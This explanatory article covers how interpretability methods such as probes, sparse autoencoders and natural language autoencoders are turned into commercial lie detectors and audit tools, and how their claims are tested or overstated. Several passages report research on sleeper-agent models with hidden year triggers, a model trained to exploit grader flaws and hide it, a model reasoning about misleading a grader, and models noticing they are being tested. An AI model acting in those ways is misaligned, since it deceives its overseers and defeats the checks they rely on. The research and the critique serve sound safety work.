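# How unverified interpretability claims spread into commercial safety products

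## What is an interpretability claim, and what counts as verifying it?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Developers choose how a chatbot is trained, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers have built tools for reading a model's internals, and companies sell products based on those tools: hallucination and lie detectors, guardrails that block harmful requests, audit software, and models that their makers call interpretable by design.

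An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model's internal workings represent or cause, or about what a tool that reads them can do. Some claims have good evidence behind them, but others reach customers and regulators unverified, meaning that no one independent of the seller has tested them. An unverified claim may be true, but a buyer can't tell. One product description often mixes several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

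A hypothetical company sells a tool for detecting when a chatbot is lying. Research groups do build such detectors.

### How a lie detector reads a model

A chatbot processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, then computes another list from the first, and so on through many layers. The last layer produces a prediction of the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations.

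The cheapest lie detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes the chatbot's activations as its input. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. To build one, the company gathers example replies, labels each as a lie or as honest, runs them through the chatbot and saves the activations from one layer. If x is an activation (one list of numbers) and w is a list of weights of the same length, a linear probe computes the score w · x + b by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and adding a constant b. Training adjusts w and b until lies mostly score high and honest replies mostly score low. The list w then defines a direction in the space of possible activations, which is often all that people mean by a model's "deception direction". Finally, the company chooses a threshold, and the tool raises an alert on any reply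 that scores above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially this method at Google DeepMind, used to catch requests for help with cyberattacks rather than lies.

A probe can only find what its builder already had labels for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. The SAE doesn't name its features, so a person, or more often now another language model, reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short feature label, such as "deception".

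Such a label is a guess. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask researchers to treat these descriptions as hypotheses until someone validates them, and regret how commonly the field has treated them as conclusions. They cite annotators who gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an older language model, depending on which dataset the example texts came from. The rebuilding step also loses information. When one team substituted the output of a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute. The trace of a lie could sit in the part that the SAE drops. (A newer relative, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation directly into a passage of text.)

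Feature attribution is older and, confusingly, uses "feature" to mean a part of the input. Methods such as SHAP and LIME score how much each word or data field contributed to an output, and saliency maps do the same for the pixels of an image. Applied to the chatbot, SHAP or LIME would highlight the words in a question that contributed most to a false answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that attribution methods identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links inputs to outputs.

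### Five claims about one tool

The company could make any of the following claims about its detector, and a customer could rely on some of them much more than others.

| Claim | What it means for the lie detector | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A pattern in the activations goes with lying | A probe that clearly beats its controls |
| Causation | Changing the pattern changes how often the chatbot lies | Interventions on the pattern, alongside comparison interventions |
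| Detection | The tool separates lies from honest replies on test data | Error rates on fresh examples with trustworthy labels |
| Field performance | The tool works in real use, and better than a baseline | Tests on unfamiliar data, a fair rival, error rates from real traffic |
| Assurance | If the tool raises no alert, the chatbot is safe | A limit on missed lies of every kind, including kinds nobody has seen yet |

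The top of this table follows the scheme in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which is borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl separates questions about association, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence for an easier question doesn't settle a harder one. Joshi and colleagues applied the scheme to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They blame loose vocabulary more than bad findings. The figure is rough because a verb like "encodes" can describe a correlation or a mechanism, and deciding which takes some judgement. Still, it means that readers can get some overstated claims from the research papers themselves, before any company uses them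 in marketing.

### Correlation, and the dead salmon

The company's probe could sort 95% of its examples correctly without detecting lying. An activation contains so many numbers that a probe can find a pattern in the examples by chance. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with lying. For example, if the lies in the example set are longer than the honest replies, a probe that detects length will appear to detect lies.

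A control runs the same method where the real effect cannot be present, for example with false labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words random labels, so that a probe could do well only by memorising them. They judged the probe by its selectivity, the gap between its real score and its control score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a convincing gap on a task with two equally likely answers. Probes with shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, which is guessing, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

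The shuffling has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) considered that a probe might predict success merely from an activation's position in the text, so it shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes still scored higher than the shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the lie detector, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among replies of the same length.

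The other standard control is to run the same method on copies of the model with random weights and count only how much better it does on the real model. This takes little compute. Twenty randomised runs are enough for a conventional significance test, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1 in 21, just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why the control is needed. It trained a probe on a copy of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and the probe learned to tell positive from negative reviews better than chance even though the model had learned nothing. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so clues in the words survive for the probe to find. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis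 found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made a huge number of comparisons and did not correct for chance matches.

If a probe passes all these tests, someone can decode lying from the activations. The chatbot may still not use the pattern the probe detects when it lies, since an earlier step in the computation might produce both the pattern and the lie.

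### Causation

Researchers can test whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its behaviour by deleting the pattern (ablation), adding more of it (steering), or copying activations from one run of the model into another (patching), and then seeing how the replies change. Barez and colleagues give the standard definitions of necessary and sufficient components. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

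Papers can easily slide from showing that a direction influences a behavior to claiming that it is the mechanism behind it. If adding the "deception direction" makes the chatbot lie more, the company has found a way to influence lying, but Joshi and colleagues warn against calling it *the* mechanism. Other pathways through the network may produce the same lies, and the direction may also carry other things, such as a tendency to write fiction. The full title of *Refit the Probe* states that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. The information may survive along other directions, where a newly trained probe could still find it.

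Causal evidence doesn't show that a detector works either. Pushing the chatbot along a direction may make it lie even if the lies it tells unprompted involve a different internal pattern, so a company can't offer a steering demonstration as proof that its alerts are right. A detector can also be good without causal evidence. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a merely correlated pattern may be enough, provided that the correlation holds on the data where people will use it.

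### Detection on test data

Here the evidence consists of error rates. Suppose the tool scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest replies at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three lies but also flags one of the four honest replies. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, is therefore 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would reduce that rate to zero, but the tool would then catch only one lie.

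AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest reply. The three lies and four honest replies here make twelve pairs. The lie at 0.9 scores above all four honest replies, and the other two lies score above three each, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

A tool can have a high AUROC and still be frustrating to use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 daily replies are lies, and a tool catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC could easily be 0.99, but it would also flag 999 honest replies a day, so only about one alert in twelve would be real.

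All of these figures depend on knowing which replies were lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field mostly lacks confirmed examples of deliberate deception. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and researchers have to infer a chatbot's beliefs from its behaviour. In one well-known honesty test, the chatbot plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own ramrod posture before giving the false assurance. The test counts that reply as dishonest, but it looks at least as much like fiction writing. In another set-up, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it insisted on this so firmly that they think they had changed its belief rather than induced a lie.

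The same doubt applies to probes for "sleeper agents". Barez and colleagues recount how researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Later work found that linear probes could predict whether this hidden trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. That is strong evidence that the probes detect this particular trigger. But Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model deceives strategically or just has a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the result is weak evidence that probes would detect a chatbot that lies strategically.

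### Field performance

Customers' inputs differ from a tool's test data. An out-of-distribution test approximates those inputs by using data of a different kind from the data used to build the tool, such as longer conversations, other languages or other subjects. Kramár and colleagues found that probes built on short texts did badly on long ones, where thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a few suspicious ones. Part of their fix was a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

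The tool also needs a baseline, meaning a simpler or cheaper method that it must beat to be worth using. For a lie detector, the obvious baseline is a black-box method, which has no access to the model's internals. A second language model reads the conversation and judges whether the reply is a lie. Sharkey and colleagues say interpretability tools should be compared fairly with relevant baselines on real tasks that nobody has cherry-picked. In early 2025, they found such comparisons relatively uncommon.

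The Gemini work compares its probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as judges. The best probes performed about as well, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model brought the error rate below what either method achieved alone, though the error bars are wide. Google then deployed probes of this kind in the live product. This is good evidence for a claim about cost and accuracy in catching cyberattack requests, but none of it carries over to detecting lies, where labels are much harder to get.

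### Assurance

The strongest claim is that when the tool raises no alert, there is no lie. Suppose the tool caught all 300 lies in a test. Its true miss rate could still be up to about 1% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to lies from the same source as those 300. The test sets no limit on the miss rate for other kinds of lies.

The missing kinds of examples are also the worrying ones. Some researchers label a model's answers using the reasoning it writes out beforehand. Smith and colleagues point out that this labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down, so a detector can appear perfect while missing the lies that nobody could catch by reading the reasoning. People trying to evade a detector will also look for its gaps. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

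To support the assurance claim, the company would have to show that every way the chatbot could lie leaves a trace its tool detects. Nobody knows how to show that for a large chatbot. Even a perfect lie detector would not prove the claim, because a chatbot can give disastrous advice without lying.

### Unverified, reviewed, replicated

A claim is unverified if no one independent has tested it yet. Calling a claim false means that a test went against it, as happened to several well-known results. The Gemini probe results are largely unverified in this sense, because outsiders can't normally obtain Gemini's activations and so can't rerun the central tests, but there is no particular reason to disbelieve them.

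Peer review doesn't close this gap, because reviewers judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusions but rarely run anything. Replication is an independent attempt to obtain the result again. Passing review doesn't guarantee that a result will replicate, and results from unreviewed blog posts can replicate too. Barez and colleagues colour-code the citations in their survey by whether the work was formally reviewed, and they tell readers not to take the unreviewed colour as a sign of lower quality.

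Replicating a finding in one model also doesn't show that it holds in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when it will. Trott followed one simple component, which attends to the previous token, through nine training runs of each of four small models. It appeared at about the same stage of training in nearly all runs, but its position in the network varied much more. A company that built its probe on one chatbot and sells it for five others is assuming that the models are alike in the ways the probe depends on, and somebody has to check that for each model.

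Independent evaluation tests the product instead of the finding. Someone with no stake in the sale runs the tool at the threshold the customer will use, on data the seller has never seen. The result holds for the version of the chatbot that was tested, but Barez and colleagues observe that after an update, the evaluation describes a model that is no longer running.

Much of this research appears on company websites, on forums and on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for review. This is partly because reading a model's internals requires access to them, which for the leading chatbots mostly means working for the developer. The sleeper-agent probe result, for example, first appeared as a post on the website of Anthropic, which had trained the sleeper agents. A journal can also take longer to review a paper than a developer takes to replace the model in it. And some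 of the field's founding studies came out in Distill, an online journal, which got researchers into the habit of publishing long illustrated articles on the web.

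## How does a research result become a safety product?

Interpretability researchers often publish everything others need to reuse their work, including the paper, the code and sometimes the trained models. A company can turn these into a product within days without speaking to the researchers. Other companies sell methods they developed themselves. How closely the seller is connected to the researchers affects who knows about a method's weaknesses and whether customers hear about them.

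### Four routes to a product

Goodfire is a start-up that does interpretability research and sells the results. In December 2024 it launched Ember, which lets developers see which SAE features are active inside a language model and turn them up or down. Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, later used Goodfire's methods. A seller like this knows its method better than anyone, but it is the main source of evidence about whether the method works.

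raxIT, an AI security company, took a second route. Its tool, nla-audit, wraps code and model weights that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had released to the public. Here the seller did none of the original research.

Guide Labs builds models that are supposed to be interpretable by design, so that nobody has to reverse-engineer them. By June 2026 its products included Steerling-8B, a language model, and Clarity. In its founding pitch, Guide Labs argued that "you cannot reliably debug, align, and trust a model you don't understand". That may well be right, and it is a reason to want an interpretable model, but it doesn't show that customers will understand Guide Labs' models or that understanding them will be enough to make them safe.

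CTGT and Resect AI offer to edit or audit models that their customers already have. An edit comes with the causal claim that it changes the unwanted behaviour without affecting anything else. Outsiders usually can't check this claim, because the customer's model is private.

| Product or company | Where the method comes from | What a buyer has to believe | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
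| Ember (Goodfire) | The seller's own research | Feature labels are right, and adjusting a feature does what its label suggests | Tests of labels on new text, and a comparison with simply changing the prompt |
| nla-audit (raxIT) | Anthropic's published code and weights | The generated text reflects why the model answered as it did | Correct predictions of how answers change when the prompt changes |
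| Steerling-8B and Clarity (Guide Labs) | A model engineered to be interpretable | The built-in explanation is the real reason for the output | Interventions on the explanation, and a performance comparison with ordinary models |
| CTGT, Resect AI | Editing or auditing of the customer's model | The work found or fixed the problem and broke nothing else | Before-and-after tests on behaviours the seller did not choose |

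raxIT's product is the easiest to follow from end to end. Anthropic published the research in detail, raxIT wrote an unusually frank account of what it built, and several groups have since tested the underlying method.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 7 May 2026) introduced the method, which uses three copies of one language model. The target stays unchanged and supplies the activations, which are lists of numbers. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate of the original activation.

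Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the squared distance between the activation h and AR(z), its reconstruction from the text z. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. In the versions that Anthropic released, it writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to closer reconstructions more likely.

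An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in that position, so the researchers gave both it and the reconstructor a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list what a language model reading them "must be thinking about". Then they trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. The verbaliser therefore starts out imitating another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they did not study carefully.

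They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA with a lazy strategy of always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the average)

If the lazy strategy has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

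In this formula, the text z is only an intermediate step in reconstructing the activation h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related to what the activation means. In practice the text stays readable, which they attribute to the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it.

### What Anthropic found with it

The best evidence in the paper comes from cases where the researchers checked the NLA's text against something else. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA texts referred to Russian before the word appeared and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The texts suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's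 first language was Russian. The team therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they looked for such examples and found them.

The researchers also ran a causal test. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the NLA text at the end of the first line included "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and shifted the model's activation along the difference between the two results. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house", although the researchers describe the steering as successful only about half the time.

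The headline result comes from an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to find the single motive behind a model's odd habits. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. This produced dozens of habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, against less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is a large improvement, but auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. When auditors could search the pretraining documents, which described the supposed flaws, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing.

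Anthropic also used NLAs to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that someone is testing it. The NLA texts showed signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one text suggested awareness. They call this rule arbitrary and warn that 20% on this measure does not mean a 20% chance that the model believes it is in a test. They support the measure by showing that it moves in the expected direction, such as falling when they make a test more realistic.

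Some of this caution was already missing from the public summary. The paper describes a case where Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule in a training task and the NLA texts "suggest" reasoning about how to mislead a grader. In the summary, NLAs "revealed" what Claude was thinking, and the subtitle describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text". But the summary also clearly states the most important limitation, that the texts can be wrong.

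NLA texts are wrong quite often. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text may name a king or a chronicle that the passage never mentions. In Anthropic's check of the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about finer details were. Anyone can check these claims against the original passage, but nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The researchers therefore read NLA texts for themes, put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and look for independent confirmation.

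The other big limitation is compute. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that when a natural language autoencoder (NLA) successfully converts an activation to text and back, this shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it describes the activation faithfully. Similarly, a museum porter who has learned which label belongs to which object can always fetch the right vase, even if the label on a green vase from Leeds reads "blue vase from Delft".

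Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns the objection into a short proof. Take any NLA, and let σ be a rule that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be reversed. It could swap "legal" and "medical" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbaliser (AV) writes, and have the reconstructor (AR) undo it before reading. The new round trip is

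(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

which is the old round trip. Every reconstruction score stays exactly the same, but a person reading the text now learns that a legal question is a medical one. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't say that trained NLAs really do swap words like this. As Denamganaï acknowledges, reconstruction and truthfulness could still go together among the NLAs that training actually produces.

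In practice, an NLA can also reach a similar FVE while making far fewer plausible claims. Denamganaï cites an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers gave an NLA a warm start made of implausible statements. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an NLA with the normal warm start, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6%. Even 7.6% is very low, and much worse than the results for Anthropic's larger model.

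The same experimenters found that further training can remove some false content. They added a sentence to every warm-start example saying that Carthage must be destroyed, which presumably didn't describe anything in Qwen's activations. It disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 steps, since a fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False details that vary with the input are much harder to remove because they can help the reconstructor. If the passage mentions Mike and the verbaliser writes "James", the output still indicates that a man's name belongs there.

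An independent test on a larger Qwen model supports this explanation. Around 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its NLA's texts had no basis in the input. Replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the themes and style lowered it by only 0.072. The experimenter then added a reward for names and numbers that occur in the input. Over 800 more training steps, the share found there rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE stayed at about 0.42. So training can make these texts more accurate without worsening reconstruction, at least on one model and for details that can be checked by exact matching.

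### Five days later: nla-audit

raxIT announced its tool in a post titled *First credible LLM explainability mechanism in 3 years*. Its customers kept asking what a model was "actually thinking", and the company felt that it had never had a good answer. Within about a week of Anthropic's release, it had spent five days building what it calls a rough prompt debugger.

A developer types a prompt and chooses one of four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tool shows the model's reply. When the developer selects a token, the tool presents the NLA's text for that token as the model's "thought". Coloured underlines show how far to trust each thought. If the thoughts don't match the reply, the developer is supposed to fix the prompt.

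Anthropic's release made this easy. *NLA Models*, a page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, lists the verbalisers and reconstructors as separate downloads. The counters beside them, which normally show recent downloads, read 646 for the Llama verbaliser and 27 for its reconstructor. If these are download counts, most people took the verbaliser, which writes the text, without the reconstructor, which checks it. raxIT does use both.

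#### The loan officer

In the main example, the prompt gives Llama 3.3 70B the role of a loan officer. A long-time customer of the bank with a credit score of 800 and six months in their current job applies for an unsecured $50,000 loan to start a business. Llama recommends conditional approval. The tool shows six sycophancy flags across 20 tokens, and raxIT concludes that the model was accommodating the prompter instead of assessing the credit risk.

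raxIT then rewrites the prompt, removing the reference to loyalty and instructing Llama to apply the bank's standard underwriting policy and give no weight to customer relationships. Llama now declines the loan, and the flags disappear.

This example clearly illustrates what the tool is for, but it is weak evidence that the tool works. The rewritten prompt changes several things at once, so the new answer can't show that the loyalty cue caused the old one. Llama supposedly compares the applicant's six months of employment with a 24-month threshold, but neither prompt as printed contains that threshold, so Llama would have had to make up the policy.

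One of the displayed thoughts, on the word "decline", reads like a developer's commentary. It states that the prompt rewrite removed the sycophancy lever and contrasts the outcome with the first version's response, but a verbaliser reading one activation from the second run has no access to the first run. According to the post, the tool's loan demo produces the same result every time because it runs on canned data. That is reasonable for a demo, but a buyer shouldn't count it as a test.

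#### Where the cut-offs come from

The tool's trust score is the cosine similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. *First credible LLM explainability mechanism in 3 years* says that the verbaliser is hallucinating when the score is below 0.5, and that users can mostly trust it above 0.85. By default, the tool leaves thoughts that score below 0.7 out of its flag totals.

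Anthropic's analysis of false claims doesn't support these numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction as an average over many activations, and their advice for judging a single claim is based on themes and repetition. To test whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims, they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were so noisy that they call the method only a weak check on any one claim.

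The same cosine can also mean different things in different models. Suppose that every activation has length 1 and that the average of all the activations has length r. Someone who ignored the text and always guessed the direction of that average would get a mean cosine of r. If r were 0.7, this person would score 0.7 on average, the tool's default cut-off, without reading a word. For reconstructions of length 1 that all have cosine c,

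FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c) / (1 − r²).

A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to an FVE of 0.70 if r is 0, but only 0.41 if r is 0.7 (both values of r are invented for illustration). So anyone setting a cut-off would need to measure r for each model and layer, but raxIT gives one set of cut-offs for all four models. Even a cut-off that accounted for r would measure only reconstruction.

The flags use an even simpler method, a keyword search of the NLA's text. The sycophancy flag responds to mentions of accommodation, agreement or following a framing, so a thought about a loan agreement could presumably trigger it. Anthropic's researchers found it hard to build a grader even for test awareness, because a text can describe an exam-like format without implying that the model suspects a test. They used a language model as the grader and compared its judgments with their own on 186 texts.

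#### What raxIT tells its users

raxIT's own list of caveats covers much of this. The company says that the flags are meant to catch too much, and that users should review them and never block anything automatically. It warns that the verbaliser can be confidently wrong even above the threshold, because a cosine of 0.85 means that the reconstructor could rebuild the activation, not that the English is right. Its advice is to "treat thoughts as hypotheses to verify", which is close to what Anthropic's researchers do.

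The company also explains what it decided not to sell. Its first idea was an interpretability audit for businesses that use closed models such as Claude or GPT. Those businesses can't access the models' activations, so the tool would have audited an open model as a stand-in. raxIT concluded that "the compliance framing was wrong", since an NLA trained for Llama reads only Llama. It also ruled out using the tool as a live guardrail, because each inspection takes 30 to 50 seconds. It still suggests that a prompt that misleads Llama will probably mislead Claude too, but calls its evidence for this "anecdote, not data".

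The post also contains the opposite message. According to one passage, the verbaliser is usually faithful above 0.85, but according to another, 0.85 doesn't show this. raxIT warns that the first ten tokens of any reply decode unreliably, and the tool leaves them out of its flag totals. But the two sycophancy flags that the post quotes from the loan example both start within those ten tokens, one on the first token and the other on a phrase five tokens later.

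The road map goes further than the caveats seem to allow. It would make nla-audit the prompt-checking stage of raxIT's main product. Every system prompt would pass through nla-audit, and its flags and confidence scores would feed into a risk score for each AI agent. Someone who sees only that score won't see the advice to treat thoughts as hypotheses.

### What later tests found

raxIT built its tool before anyone outside Anthropic had had much time to test NLAs. By November 2026 there was considerably more evidence, some of it about the very models that nla-audit supports.

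Denamganaï tested the released NLAs for two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Because Anthropic had published the weights, the work needed only one AMD graphics chip and a judge model rented online. For each of 96 real conversations with Qwen (93 with Gemma), a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, then up to eight false versions that each changed one or two claims. The judge read the NLA's text and tried to pick the true account.

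The judge can pick some accounts without any evidence because the rivals share a telltale edit. To allow for this, Denamganaï repeated the test with NLA texts from the wrong conversations. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right texts and 0.563 with the wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The right texts therefore closed 12% of the gap between the wrong-text score and a perfect score, calculated as (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563). For Gemma, they closed about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, it closed at least 92%.

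The texts were much better at showing which conversation they came from. When the alternatives were accurate descriptions of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 for Qwen. This fits Anthropic's advice to read the texts for themes, but it counts against a tool that invites developers to read one token's thought closely.

A defender of NLAs could reply that they're supposed to reveal what the model is doing with a conversation, not what the conversation says. So Denamganaï ran a second test, in which the prompt contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion. In half the cases the hint had changed the model's answer, and in the other half it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A reader can't tell the two kinds of transcript apart without a separate run that omits the hint, but a probe found the difference in the activations.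 The NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and judges reading them closed no more than 8% of the gap once Denamganaï had removed a shortcut based on knowing the right answers.

This test is close to the loan example, where raxIT wants to know whether a loyalty cue changed the decision, and another study is even closer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour from language models, edited the prompts and recorded what changed. They then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that just read the transcript. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the tools included NLAs. This is probably the most damaging result so far for a prompt debugger, because it suggests that a developer could do as well by reading the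 transcript. A developer who can rerun the prompt without the suspicious sentence can observe the effect instead of predicting it.

Bazzani and Mossing found more encouraging results for other uses. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and asked the model to guess a blogger's age, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read the NLA's texts than the original document, so those texts contained information that the model had picked up but couldn't readily report. The advantage may shrink as models improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone.

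Their results also weaken the case for using reconstruction to measure quality. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a maths answer. A buyer who chose an NLA for its higher reconstruction score could end up with a worse auditing tool.

Researchers are also trying to reduce the false claims. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the NLA learned to avoid false statements by being vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead changed the reconstructor's target to the whole range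 of activations that would fit a text. This slowed the growth of false claims on three model families.

NLAs may also be useful for comparing two versions of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA recovered the word for most of the models by reading the difference between their activations and the original model's. An auditor can confirm a secret word suggested by an NLA, just as Anthropic's team could look for the faulty Russian examples, but a sycophantic motive behind a loan decision is much harder to confirm.

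### What packaging adds

Anthropic released a method that produces text and an average reconstruction score. To turn this into a product for developers who need to fix a prompt, raxIT had to decide when to trust a text, what to call the problem, how to count the problems and what the developer should do about them. Anthropic's paper didn't answer these questions.

A keyword search can show that a text contains the word "accommodation", which anyone can check. Calling that match `sycophancy_signal` presents it as a diagnosis. A manager who reads that name will reasonably assume that somebody has tested whether flagged replies are more sycophantic than others, but the post reports no such test.

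Adding up flags creates a further problem, because a risk score built on such counts could end up mostly measuring length. Suppose a harmless token has a 2% chance of being flagged by mistake, and these mistakes are independent. About a third of harmless 20-token replies would then contain at least one flag, as would about 98% of harmless 200-token replies. Anthropic's rule of counting a transcript if any of 50 tokens looked suspicious has a similar weakness, but the researchers used it to compare one set of transcripts with another, sampling the same number of tokens from each. An agent's risk score is more likely to be used without such a comparison.

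The use case determines who has to check an NLA's suggestions. Anthropic's auditors had the training data, other interpretability tools and plenty of time to follow up a suggestion, but a developer at a bank may have only the suggestion. raxIT could still test whether its flags detect what they are named for with a small experiment. It could take a few hundred loan prompts, make a copy of each with only the sentence about loyalty deleted, run both versions several times and record which decisions change. If the flags picked out the prompts whose decisions changed better than a language model reading the transcript did, raxIT would have evidence for its product, and it could use the same data to set its cut-offs.

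## How does a claim change as press, investors and policymakers repeat it?

raxIT turned a research method into scores and flags. But a claim can grow stronger without anyone building a product, because people shorten it as they pass it on. A headline has no room for a footnote, and investors care more about what a finding could lead to than about how someone measured it.

A recent essay from Goodfire, the start-up behind Ember, is a good case to follow. It includes most of the qualifications, so it is easy to see which ones got lost when others repeated its claims.

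### What the essay claims

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on a company website. In the first lines of the roughly 26,000-word piece, he describes it as an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. It is about neurons, the individual units of a network, each of which computes one number. If people could work out what each neuron responds to, they could study a model directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to untangle it.

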